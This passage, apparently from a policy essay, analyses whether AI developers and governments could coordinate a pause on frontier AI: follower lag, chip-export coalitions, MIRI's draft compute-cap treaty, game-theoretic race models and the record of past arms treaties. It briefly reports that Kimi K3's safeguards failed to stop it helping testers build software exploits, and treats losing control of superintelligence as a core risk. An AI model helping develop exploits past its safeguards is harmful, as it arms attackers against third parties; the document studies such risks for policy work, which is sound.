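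The calculation above assumes that followers continue at the same speed. If they slow to a fraction *s* of that speed, a lag of *L* months lasts *L/s* months. A 4-month lag would therefore last 12 months if they slowed to a third of their original speed, and a 7-month lag would last as long if they slowed to 58 per cent.

If the leaders halted, followers might slow down too, because they learn from leaders. A leader's publications show rivals which methods work. Rivals can also train their own models on the answers a leader's products give, a practice called distillation. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it was better at hacking than other open models but far worse than the leading American ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible explanation.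 If followers rely this heavily on leaders' outputs, a halt at the frontier would remove part of what they learn from.

*Coordinated Pausing* includes measures that would cut off both sources. Besides halting training, developers would stop publishing related research and restrict access to similar models they had already released. Neither measure works on models whose weights are already public, so participants would have to keep frontier models closed from the start.

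Fear of the leader may also drive some followers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. A government that is mainly trying not to fall behind has less reason to hurry once the leader has stopped. But this is a claim about a government's intentions, and Chinese companies might see a chance to take the lead.

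Markets could push developers toward joining a slowdown or away from it. The *Playbook* essay says that a developer that refuses a standard its rivals have adopted will have trouble attracting staff and customers. But customers who want the most capable model would move to a developer that was still improving its own, and researchers who want to work on that model might move too. The pauses of summer 2026 lasted only weeks, which was too short to show which effect is stronger. It is therefore a large assumption that followers would slow to a third of their speed.

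The tests of Kimi K3 also somewhat support the worry that a pause would let a less careful developer take the lead. The model helped the testers develop software exploits, and its safeguards did not prevent this.

### One careful leader with a margin

The least coordination would be needed if one careful developer were far enough ahead to do the safety work alone. According to the *Playbook* essay, a lead of several months could be enough if the leader's AI systems were about as capable as people and safe to use, because the leader could run huge numbers of them as safety researchers. If these systems failed to solve the problem, they might still produce demonstrations of the danger that persuaded others to slow down. A small lead for careful developers could grow, because each improvement in their AI would speed up the next.

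Three conditions must hold at once. First, the leading company must have a margin over its rivals, but scores from April 2026 suggest that no American company was then several months ahead of all the others. Second, that margin must survive theft. According to the essay, good though imperfect security could make stealing a model take months, which may be all the time the leader needs. Third, the leader must be careful. A company can always argue that it should move fast now to have influence later, and the essay concedes that outsiders have no reliable way to tell whether its leadership is sincere.

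MIRI's researchers doubt that early AI systems with human-level ability could solve the safety problem quickly. More capable systems would have a better chance, but building them is the danger to be avoided. The early systems may also be unsafe, which would make their research hard to trust.

Success would still leave other developers free to build something dangerous. The *Playbook* essay imagines the American government, perhaps with others, imposing safety standards on the rest of the world by threatening sanctions, cyberattacks or harsher measures. The plan therefore needs little agreement at first but a great deal of power later. It suits someone who thinks safety will take months and one country could police the rest.

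### A coalition that controls the chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into them, mostly in two or three plants. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms make most of the specialised memory the chips need. The governments of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could together cut off most of the world's supply without the consent of anyone who only buys chips.

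Such a coalition would lengthen the follower lag. If it stretched a 4-month lag to 12 months, its members could pause for a year and finish the work in the example above. Chips usually stay useful for only a few years, so a developer who could not replace them would fall further behind over time.

But the coalition can't control existing chips. MIRI's researchers estimate that smugglers have already brought 100,000 to 1 million Nvidia H100 chips into China, which also has a young chip industry of its own. By MIRI's figures, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could take about three hours to complete the largest training run that its proposed treaty would allow. Controlling new chips would therefore take years to have much effect, while the lag it is meant to lengthen is only months.

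A chip coalition also doesn't restrain its own members, who include the leader. Unless they agree to hold back too, the coalition keeps the leader ahead and lets it decide how to use that advantage. China would have good reason to see a coalition that excludes it as an attempt to win the race, which is the reaction Rendall and colleagues want to avoid. Controlling chips looks sufficient only if the members also restrain their own AI development, and only while a modest amount of computing power cannot produce a dangerous system.

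### Nearly everyone

MIRI's researchers reject both answers. They think that anyone who builds superintelligence with current methods will probably lose control of it, so *p* is close to 1 for every developer who gets that far. If they are right, reducing *n* from ten to one barely lowers the risk, and *n* has to be zero.

The draft treaty limits training by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 FLOP and the applicable ban, a developer must hand over its code and data for inspection, use only approved techniques and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Runs below 10^22 FLOP are unrestricted.

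The ban would severely restrict AI development, because between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded its limit of 10^24 training operations by mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, used about three times the limit, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-5 used 66 times the limit. The ban would let people keep using these models but not build their successors.

To enforce the caps, the treaty would cover every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, owners would have to move these clusters to declared sites open to monitoring, though they could keep the chips and run existing AI on them. The threshold is set at 16 H100s because they need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24, so a smaller cluster could not break the ban in a practical time. The draft's weak point is finding small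 clusters. It says that sites with 100,000 chips should be easy to locate and those with 10,000 fairly easy, but that detection is uncertain at 1,000 and may become quite difficult below 100.

The United States and China would run the agreement through a council on which each has a veto. Other states would join to get access to chips, because members could not sell them to outsiders. A state that stayed out and tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it does for nuclear material. A member leaving the agreement would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

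The proposal sets no end date for the agreement and says the halt may have to last decades. It accepts that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but considers this too uncertain to rely on. It also acknowledges that the United States would lose its lead, that governments could abuse the monitoring, and that the political will for the treaty does not exist. It describes its numerical thresholds as best guesses.

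The case for near-universal membership depends more on the length of the halt than it may seem to. MIRI itself estimates that an agreement between the United States and China alone would provide a couple of years, which is enough if the safety work takes 12 months. Everyone has to join only if the work takes longer than the next country needs to catch up. People who disagree about membership may therefore be disagreeing about how hard the safety problem is.

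### How better algorithms erode a compute cap

A cap on operations limits what AI can do only as long as the same number of operations produces the same capability, but researchers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* every year, a fixed amount of computing achieves *g^t* times as much after *t* years. The table applies this formula to the draft's ban at 10^24 operations and to the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored.

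| Yearly gain | Gain after three years | What a run at the cap is then worth, in operations at the starting efficiency | Time 16 H100s then need to match a run at the original cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 27x | 2.7 × 10^25 | 27 days |
| 6x | 216x | 2.2 × 10^26 | 3.4 days |
| 60x | 216,000x | 2.2 × 10^29 | About 5 minutes |

At the lowest rate, the cap still slows developers down after three years, although by then they can stay under it and train a model that would once have taken 27 times as much computing power. At the highest rate, the cap hardly constrains anyone.

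The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues that MIRI's researchers rely on. It is an average over past years, and a single invention can bring a larger gain. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold gain by itself, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The sixfold and sixtyfold rates are assumptions, meant to show what would follow if progress ran at two or twenty times the historical average.

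Comparisons between individual models show how uncertain any single rate is. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek's R1 model of May 2025 matched the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, with about an eighth of the computation. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 of January 2026 scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4, released six months earlier, with about 1/86 of the computation, though Epoch AI marks its figure for Grok 4 as speculative.

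These gaps would far exceed threefold if read as yearly rates, but the older model may have used its computing wastefully, and the newer one may have learned from other models' answers. A safer comparison is between DeepSeek's V3.2 of December 2025 and the company's model from May, because the two used about the same amount of computing. V3.2 scored four points higher. These comparisons show capability rising quickly at a level of computing only about four times the proposed cap, but they don't settle whether the true rate is nearer 3 or 60.

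As algorithms improve, more people also have to take part. At the threefold rate, the treaty would have to lower its 16-chip threshold to less than one chip within three years to keep the same protection. Inspectors would then be looking for individual owners instead of data centres, and eventually for ordinary home computers. MIRI's researchers doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

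Their draft treaty has two defences against this. Its technical body could lower the caps immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to approve the change. The treaty would also ban research that makes training more efficient, which would affect a fairly small group at first. MIRI's researchers estimate that the leading companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, while about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences.

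A research ban that worked imperfectly would still help for a while. If it cut the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, the computing permitted under a fixed cap could achieve about 3 times as much after three years, instead of 27 times as much. After ten years, though, it could still achieve 58 times as much. A halt meant to last decades therefore needs either a nearly complete stop to the research or caps that keep falling.

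## How much restraint self-interest would produce

No world authority can make the United States or China obey a cap on AI training. Each government would comply only while it thought restraint served its interests better than racing. Companies are in a similar position when no government enforces their promises to each other. One way to estimate how much coordination to expect is therefore to ask how much restraint self-interest alone would produce.

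Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. If everybody drives on the left, no driver gains by switching to the right. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good. A race in which every developer cuts corners can be an equilibrium, because a developer that became careful alone might lose. Restraint that nobody enforces will last only if it is also an equilibrium.

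### A race that rewards cutting corners

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

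A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, every team knows every other team's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*, which is its chance of avoiding disaster. The runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ, so its expected payoff from winning is less than *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. Undercutting is worthwhile only if *s* is above Δ/*e*, so Δ/*e* is the most safety the leader can choose without being undercut. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety of 0.2 and takes an 80 per cent risk of disaster.

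The table uses the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues with μ set to 2, so the largest possible gap in capability counts twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Risk of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
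| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk, as one would expect. More surprisingly, so does teams' knowledge of where they stand. A team that doesn't know where it stands sees only a small chance that cutting corners will change the result. A team that knows it is weak can see that caution will probably mean defeat, and one that knows its rival is close can see that cutting safety slightly might be enough to win.

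However, extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals. When μ, the importance of capability, is 6 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 2.1 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five.

The finding about knowledge also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxed this assumption by giving the weaker side some chance of winning by luck. In that case, states that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety sharply. The second effect outweighs the first, making shared knowledge more dangerous than private knowledge, only when a small lead almost guarantees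 victory. This matters for verification because inspectors who check whether a rival is keeping an agreement may also reveal how advanced its work is. Not knowing a rival's capability can also be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall Einstein's remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one.

In both models, a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. They therefore leave out governments that fear extinction more than defeat, which are the kind most likely to hold back.

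### When losing control is worse than losing the race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, drops that limit. It models two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, while a state that races has a safety level, *s*, of 0.85, so if it wins it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI.

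Four quantities determine what the states do. The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, so the loser gets nothing when *W* = 1. The harm from losing control, *C*, falls on both states whoever wins, and it can exceed 1. Technological uncertainty, σ, is meant to reflect doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. In the equations, it sets how much luck affects who wins.

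If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

*P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))*

Racing against a rival that pauses works like an extra lead of 0.15. When the two states are equally capable and σ is 0.2, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning if they make the same choice, while a state that races alone has a 68 per cent chance. At σ = 0.1, where luck matters less, the state that races alone has an 82 per cent chance.

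Now suppose a state expects its rival to pause. Let *P_R* be its chance of winning if it races alone. Racing adds *P_R* − *P* to its chance of winning, and each unit of that chance is worth *W*. But 15 per cent of its wins turn into disasters, each of which costs it the win, worth 1, and *C* on top. It therefore pauses if

*P_R × (1 − s) × (1 + C) ≥ (P_R − P) × W*

At parity, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.2, this becomes 0.679 × 0.15 × (1 + *C*) ≥ 0.179, so the state pauses once *C* reaches about 0.76.

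If the rival races, pausing is harder to justify. Let *P_S* be the state's chance of winning if it pauses anyway, which is 32 per cent at parity. Pausing makes those wins safe. However, it hands the rival a further *P* − *P_S* of the chance of winning, and the state loses *W* in the 85 per cent of those cases that don't end in disaster. It pauses if

*P_S × (1 − s) × (1 + C) ≥ (P − P_S) × s × W*

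With the same figures, that requires a *C* of about 2.16. Solving both conditions for *C*, and writing *B* for (1 − *s*)/σ, gives the general thresholds:

*Rival pauses: C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − exp(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1*

*Rival races: C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (exp(B) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1*

Intermediate equation (5) in the paper's appendix has a sign error, which makes a factor negative when it should be positive. The final formula, equation (6), is correct.

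| Winner's advantage, *W* | Uncertainty, σ | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | *C* ≥ 0.76 | *C* ≥ 2.16 |
| 1 | 0.1 | *C* ≥ 1.59 | *C* ≥ 8.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | *C* ≥ 0.23 | *C* ≥ 1.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | *C* ≥ 0.81 | *C* ≥ 5.91 |

When *W* is 1, a *C* of 0.76 means that losing control is worse than defeat by about three-quarters of the difference between defeat and victory. That is a modest requirement for an outcome that might be human extinction, but a *C* of 8.86 is far more demanding.

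### Four situations, and how much trust they need

Three of the four situations that Roussel and colleagues name occur at parity with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.2. When *C* is below 0.76, the result is Preemption, in which both states race because neither fears losing control enough to stop. From 0.76 to 2.16, it is Trust, in which a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and both states prefer the pause. Above 2.16, it is Safe Harmony, in which a mutual pause is the only stable outcome.

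Subversion arises when one state is clearly ahead. If the leader has an advantage of 0.3, twice what a state gains by racing, it has an 82 per cent chance of winning when both pause. It will then pause whatever the follower does once *C* exceeds 0.15. The follower can raise its chance of winning from 18 to 32 per cent by racing alone, and it keeps racing until *C* reaches 1.88. Between those values of *C*, only the leader pauses. A comfortable lead therefore makes restraint easier for the leader, but it also makes the follower harder to restrain.

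In the Trust situation, whether a state should pause depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to pause. At parity with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.2, a state that sets *C* at 1 should pause only if it thinks there is at least a 70 per cent chance that its rival will. If it sets *C* at 1.5, a 30 per cent chance is enough. Greater fear of losing control and better verification can thus substitute for each other.

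Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also describe the race as a trust dilemma. The United States might race because it believes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if those beliefs are right, a race also raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of superintelligence and of damage to liberal democracy.

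### How far to rely on the thresholds

The weakest part of Roussel and colleagues' model is how it defines a pause. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no delay and no risk. This describes careful development better than a halt. In a real halt, neither state wins, and a state that broke it would have no competitor. Breaking the halt is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, so if both states value the present situation at 0.5, halfway between defeat and victory, each prefers to keep the halt only if *C* is at least 2.33. That is about three times the 0.76 required for mutual care.

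The 15 per cent risk matters just as much, and two governments that disagreed only about this number could reach opposite decisions. Roussel and colleagues chose it as a middle value from surveys of researchers, in which the median estimate is often near 5 per cent for extinction and higher for wider catastrophes. If racing brought the same speed advantage at a risk of 5 per cent, the thresholds of 0.76 and 2.16 would rise to about 4.3 and 9.6. At a risk of 30 per cent, a state would match a rival's pause even if losing control were no worse than losing the race.

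The model also has only two players and one round. Its developers expect extra players to shrink the range in which a pause is stable, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. They also note that a government is not a single decision-maker. An American president faces elections every four years, and a policy that is good for the country over decades may not help win the next one.

Even a correct model would not be enough to predict what governments will do, because they act on the *C* and *W* they perceive. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived *C* is rising, citing the 2023 pause letter, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the government safety institutes that followed. This is evidence of concern, but it doesn't show how governments weigh losing control against losing the race. Perceived *W* may have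 risen as well. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump saying in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which would put *W* close to 1 for any government that believes it.

### The case for racing

The strongest case for racing grants that AGI is dangerous but argues that a state cannot recover from holding back if a rival builds AGI first. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes Hunter Ash, who contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, so each side can hold back and still be able to retaliate. If AGI acts as soon as it exists, the only way to hold back is not to build it, and a state that has not built it cannot retaliate against a rival that has. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

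Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the same essay, adds that governments alarmed enough to negotiate would also understand that being months behind could mean being behind for good. He argues that this would make any agreement very unstable and "breakout" too easy. Beijing and Washington would each be prudent to assume that the other was working in secret. Critics of a moratorium can point to Alibaba, whose chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment.

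Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set out three further arguments for it. Aligned AGI could cure diseases and raise living standards, so delaying it would harm people. Safety researchers may need more capable models to study and to use as assistants, in which case slowing AI development would also slow safety research. If AI comes to speed up AI research, a short lead could grow into a decisive one. Many advocates of racing also fear that an authoritarian winner would make its rule permanent.

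If all this is right, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced than that both did.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* answers with a model in which a pause means that nobody builds anything. Set the present situation at 0, winning at *W* and doom at −*D*, and let *q* be the chance that the winner loses control. A state that breaks a mutual pause gets (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. This is negative once *q* exceeds

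*q\* = W / (W + D)*

Above that value, a mutual pause is stable. Ash's 50 per cent is correct only if doom is no worse than winning is good. If doom is 9 times as bad, a 10 per cent risk is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, a 1 per cent risk is enough. Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more, so on the essay's assumptions they should find a mutual pause acceptable.

The essay correctly infers that fear of losing the race never turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, because the harm from losing doesn't appear in the formula. But the fear still matters, because a state that fears losing more needs more trust in its rival before it will pause. Suppose doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good and the risk is 20 per cent. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should pause when it is at least 44 per cent sure that its rival will. If losing is five times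 as bad, it has to be 71 per cent sure. Close to the crossover, at a risk of 11 per cent, it has to be about 90 per cent sure even with the milder loss. So Ash is wrong about when a pause can be stable, but right that it is hard to reach between governments that can't see into each other's laboratories.

People may also rank the outcomes differently from the essay. One reader pointed out that an ageing leader might see superintelligence as a way to live more or less indefinitely. For such a person, the benefit of winning could be nearly as great as the harm of doom.

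Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the payoffs themselves. They doubt that AGI would let its first owner dominate everyone else. A country that was one generation behind, or that had stolen the leader's model, might still be able to defend itself. A country that saw itself falling far behind might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Racing also weakens safety research, because if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation before the next one replaces it.

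They illustrate the effect of a race with scores of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. To account for the added dangers, they cut mutual racing from 2 to 1. This makes a race worse for both sides, but each still does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0). Their conclusion that racing is in nobody's interest therefore depends on two other claims, that winning is worth less than advocates think and that a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race. They are unsure what a state should do if its rival were certain to race.

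### Whether one careful state helps

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, reduce the choice to a single comparison. Two countries develop AGI at either a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If one accelerates alone, the other's chance of being first falls from 0.5 to *x*. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c*, which covers misuse and war as well as loss of control. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

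*(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c*

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. Accelerating alone is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16. If *c* is less than 16, both countries accelerate. If *c* is more than 16, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable, and the countries need some way to settle on restraint.

In this model, no country holds back while its rival accelerates, however large *c* is. The rival has already created the full danger, so joining in adds none and improves the chance of winning. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, a state that is frightened enough pauses alone, because it might still win, and its AI would then be safe. The two models differ on whether one careful competitor makes the world safer. RAND's assumption is closer to the truth if a single reckless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, but unilateral restraint has some value if a careful winner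 could protect everyone.

Abraham and colleagues also study a race with many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. Their result is more hopeful, because repetition lets each country punish the other for cheating. With the figures above and *c* set at 10, a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. In the repeated race, both countries agree to hold back, and if either breaks the agreement, both accelerate from then on. Cheating makes the cost of 10 certain sooner or later, but the cheat gains its 16 only if AGI arrives in the round before its rival reacts. If holding back and accelerating are equally profitable until AGI arrives, restraint is stable as long as the chance of AGI in any one round is below 62.5 per cent.

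A round effectively lasts as long as it takes to notice cheating and respond, so restraint is more stable when detection is faster and less stable when AI progress is faster. The threat of retaliation deters cheating least near the end of the race, when restraint matters most, because a country that reaches AGI by cheating no longer has to fear retaliation.

It is generous to assume that, until AGI arrives, countries earn as much when both hold back as when both accelerate. Suppose the chance of AGI is 10 per cent per round, and each country earns 1 more per round when both accelerate. The extra earnings over the rounds before AGI arrives are enough to break the agreement. Companies that sell better models every few months stand to lose such earnings if they hold back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND publication, finds that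 risks that accumulate over time could instead encourage cooperation on nonproliferation.

### Coalitions that hold without an enforcer

With more than two states, each can hope that the others will hold back so that it doesn't have to. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in environmental treaties, asking which agreements would be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, even without an authority to punish them.

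In an example with ten states, each state that holds back loses 1 but gives all ten, itself included, a benefit of 0.3. No state would hold back alone, because it would lose 1 and gain only 0.3. Members of a coalition choose what is best for them as a group. Three members would not hold back, because each would gain 0.9, which is less than the 1 it loses. Four members would hold back, because each would gain 1.2 and end up 0.2 ahead.

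A coalition of four is stable because if one member left, the other three would stop holding back, and the gain of the one that left would fall from 0.2 to 0. A coalition of five is unstable because a member that left would still gain 1.2 from the other four's restraint, more than the 0.5 it gained as a member. If all ten states held back, each would gain 2, for a total of 20. The coalition of four produces a total gain of 8, most of which goes to the six states outside it.

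Raising the benefit makes the result worse in one respect:

| Benefit to each state from one state's restraint | Members of the stable coalition | Gain to each state if all ten hold back | Share of the possible total gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 9 | 0.2 | 90% |
| 0.15 | 7 | 0.5 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 2 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 5 | 20% |

When restraint does a lot of good, a few states gain by restraining themselves even if no others join them, and the rest can rely on those few. Broad agreements hold most easily where they achieve little beyond what states would have done anyway, so a long list of signatories to an AI treaty would be weak evidence that they were giving up much.

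Staying out of an AI treaty is more attractive than staying out of an emissions treaty, because an outsider might win the race instead of only enjoying cleaner air. But members of an AI treaty could discourage leaving by withholding something valuable, such as advanced chips. A state that leaves the full coalition of ten saves 1 and gives up 0.3, so it gains 0.7. It would stay if leaving meant losing access to chips worth more than 0.7 to it. For this to work, the other members must be willing to carry out the threat, even if they lose money from chip sales.

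### A line that everyone can see

Barrett's later work on climate catastrophe shows how a danger with a sharp threshold can hold a large coalition together. Suppose a catastrophe that would lower every state's payoff by 5 will happen unless the ten states together supply at least 7 units of restraint, and each unit lowers the supplying state's payoff by 1. They agree to supply 0.7 each. A state that drops out gains 0.7 but loses 5, because the total falls below 7 and the catastrophe happens. Since every state's share is needed, none can leave the work to the others, and full participation is stable without punishment.

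It is also stable for no state to hold back, because a single state's 0.7 achieves nothing if the others do nothing. The known threshold therefore turns a free-rider problem into a trust problem, like the one between two states. An agreement can solve it by giving each state a reason to expect the others to hold back.

The result depends on the states knowing where the threshold is. If they know only that it lies somewhere between 4 and 10 units, with every point equally likely, each unit of restraint within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by a sixth. That reduction is worth about 8.3 to all ten states together, but only about 0.83 to the state that supplies the unit, which is less than the state gives up. Self-interest again leads each state to cut its contribution, and experiments with hidden thresholds have produced similar failures.

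Only some beliefs about AI imply a clear threshold for disaster. If every government agreed with MIRI's researchers that the safe number of superintelligence projects is zero, each state capable of starting one would expect its own project to be enough to cause disaster, and none would have a reason to start. Governments that put the risk at 5 or 15 per cent would see the danger rising gradually, with no clear threshold. A computing cap like the one in MIRI's draft treaty would set a visible limit, but a state that wanted to go slightly over it could argue, perhaps sincerely, that the real danger began somewhere higher.

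## What past agreements suggest

A model of self-interest can show which agreements would last, but it gives little idea of how often governments make them. To estimate that, forecasters can look at earlier attempts to control dangerous technologies. In this method, called reference-class forecasting, they choose comparable cases, count how many succeeded, and adjust the success rate for how the new case differs.

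People who know the details of a plan tend to picture how it could work and forget how often similar plans failed, and the method corrects for this. But a small set of cases gives only a rough success rate. If four out of ten past attempts succeeded, the estimate would be 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 12 to 74 per cent even if those ten were a random sample.

Whether an agreement counts as a success also depends on how success is defined. In *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) chose ten arms control treaties to study, partly by how many states had ratified them, how well members complied and how much harm the treaties had reduced. A treaty can be widely ratified even if members comply poorly and it reduces little harm.

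### How well treaties work on average

Countries have made more than 250,000 treaties, and for most of them nobody has measured whether they worked. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified the effects of a treaty among more than two countries. They pooled the results of 82 of these studies in a meta-analysis, which covered 199 estimates for 53 treaties.

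The studies measured very different outcomes, so the reviewers converted each result into a Z-statistic, roughly the size of an effect divided by its uncertainty. This puts the outcomes on one scale, but a high value can come from a large effect or from a lot of data. The review is therefore better evidence on whether treaties have any effect than on how large it is.

Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, as the studies associated it with worse human rights practices and more child labour. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary by team members Poirier and Hoffman, suggests that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic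 credit because they risk little by ignoring them.

The reviewers compared four features of treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency rules, and enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Only enforcement was associated with better results. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the review's published plan, listed enforcement and policy area among the planned comparisons, so it is less likely that the reviewers found the pattern by trying comparisons until one showed a difference.

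Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties in these fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because governments may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already mean to keep. In that case, adding sanctions to another treaty would not make its members comply. Enforcement also can't be the only reason trade and finance treaties worked, because only nine of the 20 in the review had it, according to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*. Trade treaties probably also worked because exporters profit from them and press their own governments to keep them. An AI treaty that gave members access to chips would create part of the same incentive.

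Treaties negotiated by larger groups of countries also tended to have weaker effects, perhaps because each added country bargains the terms down. Studies found larger effects around the time of signing than after ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiation itself may change what governments regard as normal. Another explanation is that governments sign when they have already decided to change course.

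A policy can also work even when the treaty promoting it does not. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* notes that many tobacco policies had proved effective within countries, but nobody had properly tested whether adopting a treaty reduced smoking worldwide. Similarly, a cap on AI training might work wherever governments enforced it, but a treaty might fail to make them do so.

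The average is a weak guide for AI, partly because the 53 treaties are only about 0.02 per cent of the total. Yearly statistics can reveal a change in trade or child labour, but they can hardly show whether a treaty averted a catastrophe that might happen once in a century. The lack of a measured effect from security treaties is a good reason to distrust confident claims that they work, but a few of them may still have averted something terrible.

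### Four attempts at control

Individual cases show more about why agreements fail or last. The times below run from the first formal proposal to the day the agreement took legal effect.

| Agreement | Who had to join | What they gave up | How others could detect cheating | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | The United States and the Soviet Union above all | National control of dangerous nuclear work and, later, the American bombs | An international authority would run the plants and inspect for others | Proposed 1946, never in force |
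| Non-Proliferation Treaty | States able to build a bomb and those able to supply the technology | The bomb, for states that had none | International inspections | 1958 to 1970, about 11 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention | States with biological weapons programmes | All biological weapons | No inspections | 1968 to 1975, nearly 7 years |
| Montreal Protocol | Makers and users of ozone-destroying chemicals | Half their use of the main chemicals at first, later nearly all | National reports, trade records and air measurements | 1983 to 1989, nearly 6 years |

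In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once this system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to surrender its veto. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

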